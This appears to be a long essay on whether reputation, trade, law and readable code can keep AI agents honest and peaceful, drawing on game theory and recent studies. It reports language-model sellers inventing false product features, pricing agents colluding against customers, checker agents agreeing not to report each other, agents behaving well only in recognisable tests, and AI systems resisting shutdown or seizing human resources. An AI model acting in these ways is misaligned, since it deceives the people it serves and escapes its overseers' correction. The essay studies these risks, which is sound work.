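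*Anduin* (2026) describes a system meant to work without such checks. Many AI agents buy services for less than a cent, so paying someone to evaluate each purchase would cost far more than the purchase, and few agents leave ratings voluntarily. The system instead calculates reputations from payments that agents have already made, to make faking customers expensive.

Even if a trusted name is permanent, a firm can replace the model behind it overnight, and the new model inherits the old one's record. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with replaced code. A buyer who checks the record may therefore learn mostly about the old model.

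Copying could also make reputation a stronger check on dishonesty. If a thousand shops use the same model and customers know it, catching one shop's agent cheating gives them some reason to distrust the other 999. All the copies might then lose business. That would restrain an agent that cares about the success of its copies or its developer, but an agent that cares only about its own shop's sales would ignore most of the loss.

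### A penalty for invented features

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether the threat of a bad reputation makes AI sellers more honest. They built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 brands, with nearly 800,000 products. Each seller was a language model that knew some of its product's real features, saw its rivals' listings and wrote its own. The researchers measured what share of the features it added were false. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

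Asking the sellers to be honest did little. Under pressure to compete, sellers told to list only genuine features still invented between 63% and 80% of what they added. Of the six wordings tested, including a polite request, a strict rule and an appeal to ethics, only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty helped much, and only with two of the models. GPT-4.1-mini's share of false claims fell to 48% and Gemini's to 43%, while Gemma's stayed at 81% and Llama's at 72%.

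These figures probably exaggerate how readily the models would lie in ordinary use. Under one version of the competitive pressure, the seller's only stated objective was to beat its rivals on attractiveness. Under another, it had instructions to ignore generic disclaimers. These instructions conflicted with the request for honesty, and a seller told to ignore disclaimers may have taken that request as one of them.

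Language models acting as buyers nearly always preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one for the same product. Even Gemma, which did so least often, preferred the false listing 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature, and more often when it contained several.

The marketplace in the experiment couldn't check whether a jacket was really waterproof. It saw only complaints, and satisfied buyers also complained by mistake about 5% of the time. A simple penalty for every complaint would therefore have hurt honest sellers too. Yang and colleagues designed one that ignores complaints up to a rate of about 7.5%. Above that, a seller loses reputation in proportion to

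(1 + 3.6*r*) × (complaint rate − 7.5%),

where *r* is its current reputation, from 0 to 1. For the same excess of complaints, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with the worst. The researchers assumed that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each lie leads to fewer complaints and needs a heavier penalty. The marketplace can't check that assumption from the complaints alone.

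Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a constant penalty. Buyers also did better under it than under any other rule the researchers tried. Part of this protection works even if the seller stays dishonest, because a liar whose rating falls sells to fewer people.

The sellers themselves hardly responded to the penalty. They could see their rating and knew that sales depended on it, but when it fell they went on inventing features almost as often as sellers who faced no penalty. They became more honest only when, after each fall, the researchers sent them a note saying that whatever they had changed in their last listing was hurting them, and ending, "Reverse that specific change this round."

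With this note the sellers removed false claims, but they put them back once their ratings had recovered. The researchers then kept a reminder in the context permanently after the first fall in ratings. The share of false claims was about 60 percentage points lower than among sellers who faced no penalty in the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower in the other two. Llama levelled off at 20% and Gemma at 16%.

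Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the note mentions lost sales and never mentions lying. They gave other sellers a neutral note of the same length at the same moments, and it made no difference, so an extra pause for reflection can't explain the result. But they didn't give the "reverse that change" note to sellers who faced no penalty. Those sellers might also have withdrawn their false claims, because they had been told to undo their last change. The experiment shows that a penalty works when combined with advice on how to respond, but gives little evidence that the penalty would work alone.

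In another version, the researchers explained to the sellers in every round that false claims lead to complaints and reduce sales. The sellers often repeated this reasoning, but about half of the features they added were false. De Melo and colleagues found that newer models calculate much better, so they may not need the explanation.

They may also be better at finding out how much they can lie without penalty. The researchers told some sellers that the marketplace did not penalize a small rate of complaints, and advised them to stay just below it. The sellers misjudged the limit badly, so 47 to 77% of their added features were false and their reputations collapsed. A seller that calculated perfectly would lie as much as it could without being penalized, so its honesty would depend entirely on how well complaints distinguish liars from honest sellers. The researchers estimate that it would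 mislead 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions, and 12.5% if satisfied buyers complained by mistake four times as often.

### Sellers who keep faith with each other

The same arithmetic can lead sellers to cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Suppose two AI agents sell identical printer cartridges. If both charge a high price, each earns £100 a day. If one undercuts the other slightly, it takes all the customers and earns nearly £200 that day, but a price war then leaves both with nothing. Here *v* is £100 and *g* is just under £100, so keeping the price high pays whenever *d* is at least one half. Two agents that set prices daily easily meet that condition.

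With *n* sellers sharing the market equally, a seller who undercuts the others gains an extra *n* − 1 times its usual profit. At a daily *d* of 0.99986, the condition would hold for up to about 7,100 sellers. No real cartel could be that large, because its members would have to agree on a price and quickly notice when anyone cut it. But software can monitor thousands of prices at once, and faster reactions reduce what a seller gains by undercutting.

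Experiments have found collusion of this kind. As Yang and colleagues recount, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that even simple pricing algorithms learn to collude from their payoffs alone. In 2025 Agrawal and colleagues found that language-model agents colluded without an explicit agreement when they repeatedly faced each other in an auction.

These sellers' understanding with each other makes customers who have no part in it pay too much. Seen alone, the way the sellers treat each other might look admirable, since each gives up an easy profit day after day to keep an understanding that no court would enforce. A public record of past dealings helps buyers avoid cheats, but it can also help colluding sellers find out which of them broke the understanding. Frequent dealing protects the people whose future business an agent needs, but the agent may be able to harm people whose business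 it doesn't need.

### Would good law make values unimportant?

Courts can protect people who have no future business to offer, as long as someone enforces the judgments. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer law to values* that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether everyone shares a workable law.

Hanson asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. Most people would want friends there, work that pays, cheap goods and little risk of robbery. Hardly anyone would choose a country by its inhabitants' answers to the World Values Survey. Hanson thinks the same standards should apply to robots. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, he says, people shouldn't much care what exactly the robots want. He allows for small exceptions, such as a person who likes empty hiking trails and so has a reason to prefer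 neighbours who don't hike.

Hanson compares people in a later period, when robots can do nearly everything better than they can, to a pensioner choosing a country to retire in. She has few skills to sell, but she can live comfortably on her savings if the young respect her property. He expects people to be safest if robots use the same law among themselves as they do with humans.

The obvious objection is that the robots might change or ignore the law once they no longer need people. One reader asked what would happen if they wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and pointed out that, through most of history, powerful people have cheated in markets and courts whenever nobody could stop them.

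In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson accepts that law can't stop everyone else from agreeing to kill or enslave a small group, and says people could do this to retirees today. The post is about uploads, human minds that run on computers, and he recommends letting them live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. Shared institutions make it riskier to single out one group, because if a court lets the young take pensioners' savings, everyone else with savings has reason to worry about who will be next.

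Calculation may not be the only thing that protects pensioners, because most people would also find it repugnant to rob them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concludes that creatures without empathy would probably find it somewhat easier to organise a majority against a minority. It also observes that people without empathy are almost as safe to be around as anyone else, although they cheat more. But they live among people who do have empathy, under laws made mostly by such people. A society entirely of calculating agents could obey the same laws only as long as enough of them expected to benefit.

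### Contracts between people and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems with human-level abilities and goals of their own should benefit from law by having the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal depends only on whether the systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

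Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may switch it off or retrain it if the system's goals turn out to be wrong. A capable system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore gets more by attacking, whatever the other does.

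The two sides can't rely on a peace treaty, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But Salib and Goldstein think the two sides can make smaller contracts. A company might give an AI system an hour of computing time in return for the design of a vaccine. An ordinary court could enforce this contract, and both sides would gain. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking.

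This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more deals are needed. But discounting also limits the total value of the deals, however many there are. If each deal is worth 3, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor from one deal to the next. With a yearly factor of 0.95, one deal a day is worth about 21,300 in total, so peace is the better choice. One deal a week is worth only about 3,040, so attacking is better even if the deals would continue forever. The argument therefore needs frequent or valuable trade. Salib and Goldstein do expect a lot of trade, since they imagine billions of contracts.

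Like any argument from repeated dealing, it also works only if the two sides don't know when their dealings will end. Even when trade is worth more than victory, each side should attack if it expects the other to, because being attacked while trading leaves it with nothing. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights would help here too, because it would signal that people intend to trade.

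Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims once traded have less religious violence today, and Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies may have changed their attitudes as well as their calculations, so the findings are weaker evidence about an agent whose values stay fixed.

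The main objection, which Salib and Goldstein raise themselves, is that people may eventually have nothing to sell that an AI system wants, and the system would then gain more by seizing their resources than by trading for them. They answer with comparative advantage. Suppose Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges $300. Alice is twice as fast but still saves $200 by hiring Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500.

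An AI system could employ people for the same reason. If it is short of computer chips and has extremely valuable uses for them, it might pay people to maintain its servers rather than use chips to control robots. This works however capable the system becomes, provided that people don't use up whatever it is short of. People don't need specialised chips to live, but they do need energy, so a system short of energy would have reason to do the maintenance itself and take the power that people were using.

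Copying could weaken the incentives as well. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, because many copies that coordinated easily might no longer need to keep the peace. They would also withhold rights to privacy and self-improvement. AI systems could keep their contracts and property only if they did not use their wealth to become more able to harm people.

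## Would agents without passions have less to fight about?

The peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for depends on both sides calculating what they would lose by attacking. Eighteenth-century writers would have recognised that hope, because they blamed wars largely on kings who didn't calculate. If passion causes conflict, agents without passions should have little to fight about.

### What passion adds to a quarrel

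A calculating agent doesn't want glory, so a victory is worth no more to it than whatever it wins. It doesn't want revenge, so it won't spend money punishing someone unless the punishment will bring it something later. It also doesn't panic and attack because of a rumour. (Some current models have states that work a little like anger or desperation, so they only approximate such an agent.)

Each of these passions has made quarrels worse. The economist Robert Frank opened *Passions Within Reason* (1988) by describing how some of the Hatfields massacred members of the McCoy family. As Prospect points out, the killers gained nothing and provoked revenge, and a purely rational person would not have pursued the feud.

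In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked whether wars could still happen between states that calculate correctly and bear their own losses. This excludes states with irrational leaders, and those whose leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He found that there is nearly always a deal that both states would prefer to fighting, but that they may fail to reach it.

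### A fight over $100

Suppose two sides are bargaining over how to split $100, and either can fight instead. A fight costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each on average. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because peace saves the $40 that a fight would cost them in total.

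Unequal strength doesn't change this. If one side would win 80% of the time, fighting is worth $60 to it and nothing to the other. The weaker side gets a worse deal, but both sides still prefer war less than any split that gives the stronger side between $60 and $100.

Now suppose one side is a king who would enjoy the glory of the fight as much as receiving $50. Fighting is worth $80 to him, and his neighbour still won't accept less than $30. They would need $110 to satisfy both, so they fight. The writers Hirschman studied were right about this king. If a calculating council took his place, there would again be a deal that both countries preferred to fighting.

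### Calm agents can bluff

Deals also disappear when both sides are too confident. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting and won't accept less. With costs of $20 each, a deal exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%.

Two rational sides with the same information should agree about the odds, so in Fearon's account, if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at one in two. In terms of the $100, Russia would have held out for about $80 and Japan for $30. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it couldn't easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and revealing its plans would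 have made winning harder.

Two sides that agree about the odds can still fail to reach a deal if one doesn't know what a fight would cost the other. Suppose both know that the odds are even, and Ann, whose costs are $20, makes Bob a single offer. She thinks a fight is equally likely to cost Bob $10 or $45. If it would cost him $10, he won't accept less than $40. If it would cost him $45, he'll accept $5. Ann can offer $40, which he'll accept either way, and keep $60. If she offers $5, she has an even chance of keeping $95 and an even chance of a fight, from which she can expect $30. That averages $62.50, so she offers $5 and risks a fight that both would rather avoid.

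Ann could ask Bob what a fight would cost him, but he would say $10 even if it were false, because the answer is worth $35 to him. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Germans largely ignored such warnings because their own foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but such actions can start a war.

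An agent without passions has as much reason to bluff as anyone else, and it won't give itself away by blushing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as AI agents become more capable, their reasons for keeping information private will limit what they share more than technical obstacles will. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems. He thinks information failures are especially likely there, because people struggle to measure what an AI system can do or interpret how it works, and because the two sides analyse information differently.

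Lower fighting costs would make this worse. If a fight costs each side $1 instead of $20, a deal is possible only when their estimates add up to 102% or less, so a very small misjudgement can rule out peace. An AI agent that loses no soldiers and attacks through software might have costs that low.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other main explanation doesn't depend on secrets. He imagines two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealing kept Smith's merchants honest, but it doesn't help here, because a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate.

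In the $100 example, the advantage of surprise has to be large to rule out every peaceful split. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55 to either side, and no division of $100 gives both of them $55. If the attacker wins only 65% of the time, attacking first is worth $45, so splits between $45 and $55 are still safe. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages large enough to rule out every split have caused many wars. Even the leaders of 1914, who exaggerated the value of striking first, had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage of surprise more often narrows the range of safe deals, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

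A shift in power creates the same difficulty, because a side that is growing stronger can't make a binding promise not to demand more later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem for a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI.

Finally, the sides may be fighting over something they can't divide, as in the dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, since the sides can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible goods are really another commitment problem, because even if both sides prefer a lottery to a war, someone has to make the loser accept the result. AI agents might find it easier than princes to take turns, since two agents that need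 the same computer can use it on alternate days.

### A nation of merchants

Fearon treats each state as a single calculating agent. Some early critics of commerce worried instead about what happens within a state when most of its people care only about gain.

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson raised this worry in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). People who want to get on with their business value a government that keeps order and leaves them alone. Ferguson thought this tranquillity was closer to despotism than people supposed, because citizens who enjoy it lose the habit of defending their liberty. Alexis de Tocqueville made a similar point in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He described people so absorbed in their private affairs that they neglect the most important one, remaining their own masters. A small group that wants power can then take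 it without much resistance.

Hirschman noticed that this seriously weakens Montesquieu and Steuart's older hope that commerce would restrain the ruler. If commerce tames everyone except one ambitious man, he is freer than before.

Calculating agents could be in the same position. Suppose a thousand AI agents trade in a marketplace that another agent is trying to take over. Each trader that resists spends £10 and makes the whole market safer, which is worth £5 to each of the thousand. Its resistance is worth £5,000 in total, but the trader itself loses £5, so if the traders count only their own profit, none of them resists. An angry shopkeeper might resist anyway. The traders could solve the problem with a rule that made everyone contribute, but they would have to set it up before the ambitious agent could stop them.

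Antoine Barnave, a politician of the French Revolution, questioned whether merchants' virtues add up to a virtuous nation. He observed that merchants stay thrifty and keep their morals while the public in a commercial nation becomes extravagant and dissolute. This can happen because a thrifty man can get rich by selling luxuries to people who can't afford them. In the same way, an arms dealer might keep every contract while supplying both sides in a war, and someone who checked only his contracts would find nothing wrong.

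### Is steady greed harmless?

Eighteenth-century writers liked that the desire for money is constant and never satisfied, because it made merchants predictable. Fearon's model suggests that an insatiable desire also makes an agent harder to make peace with. Suppose a ruler values the first $50 more than the second. He would rather have $50 for certain than fight for an even chance of $100, so he has a reason to make a deal even if fighting costs nothing. An insatiable agent might value the hundredth dollar as much as the first, in which case it would be indifferent between the deal and a fight that costs nothing.

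An insatiable agent also has more to quarrel about. A king who wants a particular province may leave his neighbours alone once he has it, but an agent that can always use more computing power has a reason to want what everyone else owns. It may trade for those things, and often will while trade is easier than force, but its restraint depends on trade remaining easier.

Interest can lead to war with little anger involved. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait as an attempt to prevent Iraq from gaining control of so much oil that it could extract concessions from oil-dependent countries. A calm assessment of future oil prices could have supported the decision to fight.

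Fearon set aside leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the harm, but a firm's agent may be in their position. If the firm keeps the profit from an aggressive move and its customers or neighbours bear the damage, an agent that calculates perfectly can still recommend a fight that destroys more than it gains. The eighteenth-century writers were right that some passions are dangerous, but removing passion leaves several other causes of conflict.

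### What anger is for

Robert Frank's book raises the opposite worry, that an agent without passions may do worse because others can't rely on its threats and promises. As Collins (2012) summarises it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt stops people from cheating when a dispassionate calculation would favour it, and anger makes them punish a cheat when calculation would favour saving their money. Frank sees both emotions as commitment devices, which bind a person to do something that won't benefit him when the time comes.

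The ultimatum game shows how anger can pay. A calculating responder who cares only about money will accept $1 out of $100, so a proposer who knows this offers no more. But if the proposer knows that unfairness makes the responder angry enough to refuse anything below $40, she offers $40. The angry responder earns more than the calculating one, and he never has to carry out his threat.

A calculating responder could announce that he will refuse less than $40, but once he is offered $1 he has no reason to refuse it. The proposer can work this out, so the announcement doesn't deter a low offer. Anger makes the threat believable because the responder will still be angry when the offer arrives.

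In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, researchers tested whether a visible sign of anger makes a threat more believable. Proposers read a demand while watching a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. They offered more to the angry face when the demand was for 70% of the money, which they might well doubt, but the expression made no difference when the demand was for an even split, which was credible anyway. This is roughly what Frank's theory predicts.

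Guilt makes promises credible, just as anger makes threats credible. Suppose a shop owner wants to open a branch in another town, where the manager could steal without anyone finding out. If he runs it honestly, she earns £30,000 a year from the branch and he earns £30,000 more than in his present job. If he steals, she loses money. A manager who only calculates would steal, so she doesn't open the branch and he keeps his present job. A manager who would feel too guilty to steal can have the better job, if she can tell that he is honest.

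The New York Review of Books, in a discussion of Frank, wrote that calculating and selfish people would chronically do worse than emotional ones. The calculating and selfish lose opportunities that depend on other people believing them.

The same temper that earns a responder a good offer in the ultimatum game can also lose them money or start a feud. If the proposer hasn't noticed how angry the responder is and offers $20, the responder refuses and loses the $20. Two people who each refuse to accept less than $60 will never agree on how to split $100.

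A calculating agent can also copy some of what anger does. If it expects more deals, it may refuse a bad offer in order to build a reputation. Fearon explains some hopeless wars this way: a small state may fight a much larger one to show that it would be hard to subdue. In a one-off deal, reputation doesn't help, so the agent needs another way to make its threats credible.

### Deciding in advance to keep agreements

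*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on an idea from the philosopher David Gauthier, and that critics have badly damaged that idea. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that a rational person would accept moral limits on pursuing his own advantage. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits him most at the moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, even when he could gain more by cheating them, and defects against everyone else.

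The same one-off prisoner's dilemma as before gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Like the principled traders in the earlier example, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones if everyone can see everyone else's disposition, but not if nobody can. Gauthier thought people were in between, or "translucent".

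Suppose half the population is constrained. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other 60% of the time and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, he is sometimes fooled into cooperating. These are the average earnings:

| | Fooled 20% of the time | Fooled 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 1.40 | 1.60 |

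So constrained maximisers do better than unconstrained ones in the first case but not in the second. With these payoffs and an evenly divided population, they do better only if they are more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, they must be more than 6.5 times as likely, because constrained maximisers then rarely meet each other.

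A person who recognises a constrained partner could still earn 5 instead of 3 by cheating him. MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier's answer is that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers didn't accept this. It may be rational to take a pill that makes you keep every promise, but that doesn't make keeping a ruinous promise rational. Gauthier later abandoned constrained maximisation.

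Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may work only for a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above has the same limitation, because it assumes that half the population is already constrained. If everyone else is straightforward, the first person to become constrained can only lose, since he sometimes cooperates by mistake and never meets anyone like himself.

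Some of this argument matters less for an AI agent. A person can't become trustworthy just by deciding to, but a developer may be able to train a model to keep its agreements without recalculating each time. It makes no difference to the agent's partners whether philosophers would call each of its choices rational, but they do need to know that it has this disposition. The agent's own description isn't enough evidence, because a dishonest agent can describe itself in exactly the same words.

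### Programs that read each other

Computer programs offer a more direct solution because one program can read another. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a game in which players submit programs to choose for them, and each program can read the other's text first. He proposes a short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players in the one-off prisoner's dilemma above submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the texts differ, so the other program defects too and the player who switched earns 1. Any other change also makes the texts differ, so no change can earn him more than 1. Neither player has a reason to change his program, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

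This kind of cooperation doesn't require a conscience or the prospect of future deals. In the ordinary game, a player can cheat while his partner is still cooperating. In this version, he has to change his program to cheat, and his partner's program responds to the change before either player earns anything.

But the short program is fragile. If one player adds a space or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though both would otherwise have cooperated. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that usually simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. With a small probability it cooperates without simulating, so two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

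*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Roughly, its program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two of these programs will cooperate if they can search long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem says that it can also prove the statement itself. The code of the two programs guarantees that they will both cooperate if they find a proof that they will, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists for them to find. The programs can have quite different texts, and neither can be tricked into cooperating with a program that defects.

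Players who can read each other's programs can still end up with an unfair outcome. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibrium can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what he could secure if the others tried to minimize his payoff. In this game, one player's program might always cooperate while the other's cooperates only 40% of the time. The first player would then average 1.2 and the second 4.2. The first would get only 1 if he refused this arrangement, so he has no reason to leave it.

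The players may therefore compete to commit first. An agent whose code shows that it would accept $31 of the $100 will probably be offered $31, so it has a reason to switch to code that makes it refuse anything less than $60. If its rival has done the same, they fight. Readable code would prevent bluffing, but it could lead agents to behave much like two stubborn people. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists incompatible commitments of this kind among the reasons intelligent agents may fail to cooperate.

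### What would real AI agents have to show?

Language models can already write and read short programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code.

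They then had agents based on Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, and let each agent read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive tried more tricks but didn't earn much more than their opponents. When the researchers calculated which types would spread, both cooperative and deceptive agents could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score took over, so being able to read each other's code didn't guarantee cooperation.

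These agents exchanged short Python programs, but an AI agent's decisions come from billions of weights, which nobody can read the way they would read a short program. Two agents with identical weights may also behave differently if one has secret instructions in its context. To use Tennenholtz's program directly, an agent would have to show its partner its weights, instructions, memory and any software that could override them, and prove that these are what will run. Tennenholtz avoids the need for that proof by having a shared computer run both programs.

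Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied what happens when agents can see only part of each other. They proved that if each agent can change what it will do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both agents therefore defect. Testing a partner beforehand doesn't help if the partner can recognise the tests, because it can behave well in them and cheat afterwards. In their experiments with eight simple programs, greater transparency generally led to more cooperation.

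More cooperation between AI agents isn't always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues are partly concerned with agents that are supposed to check one another's work. If two such agents can read each other well enough, they may agree not to report each other, which is collusion against whoever asked them to check.

It is more practical for agents to hand particular decisions to small programs that both can read. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent might let a program on a trusted computer hold the payment and release it when a delivery company confirms that a parcel has arrived. Neither agent needs to have good values or expect another deal. But the program controls only the payment. If the seller promised a silicone watch case and put a hard plastic one in the parcel, the program would still release the money.
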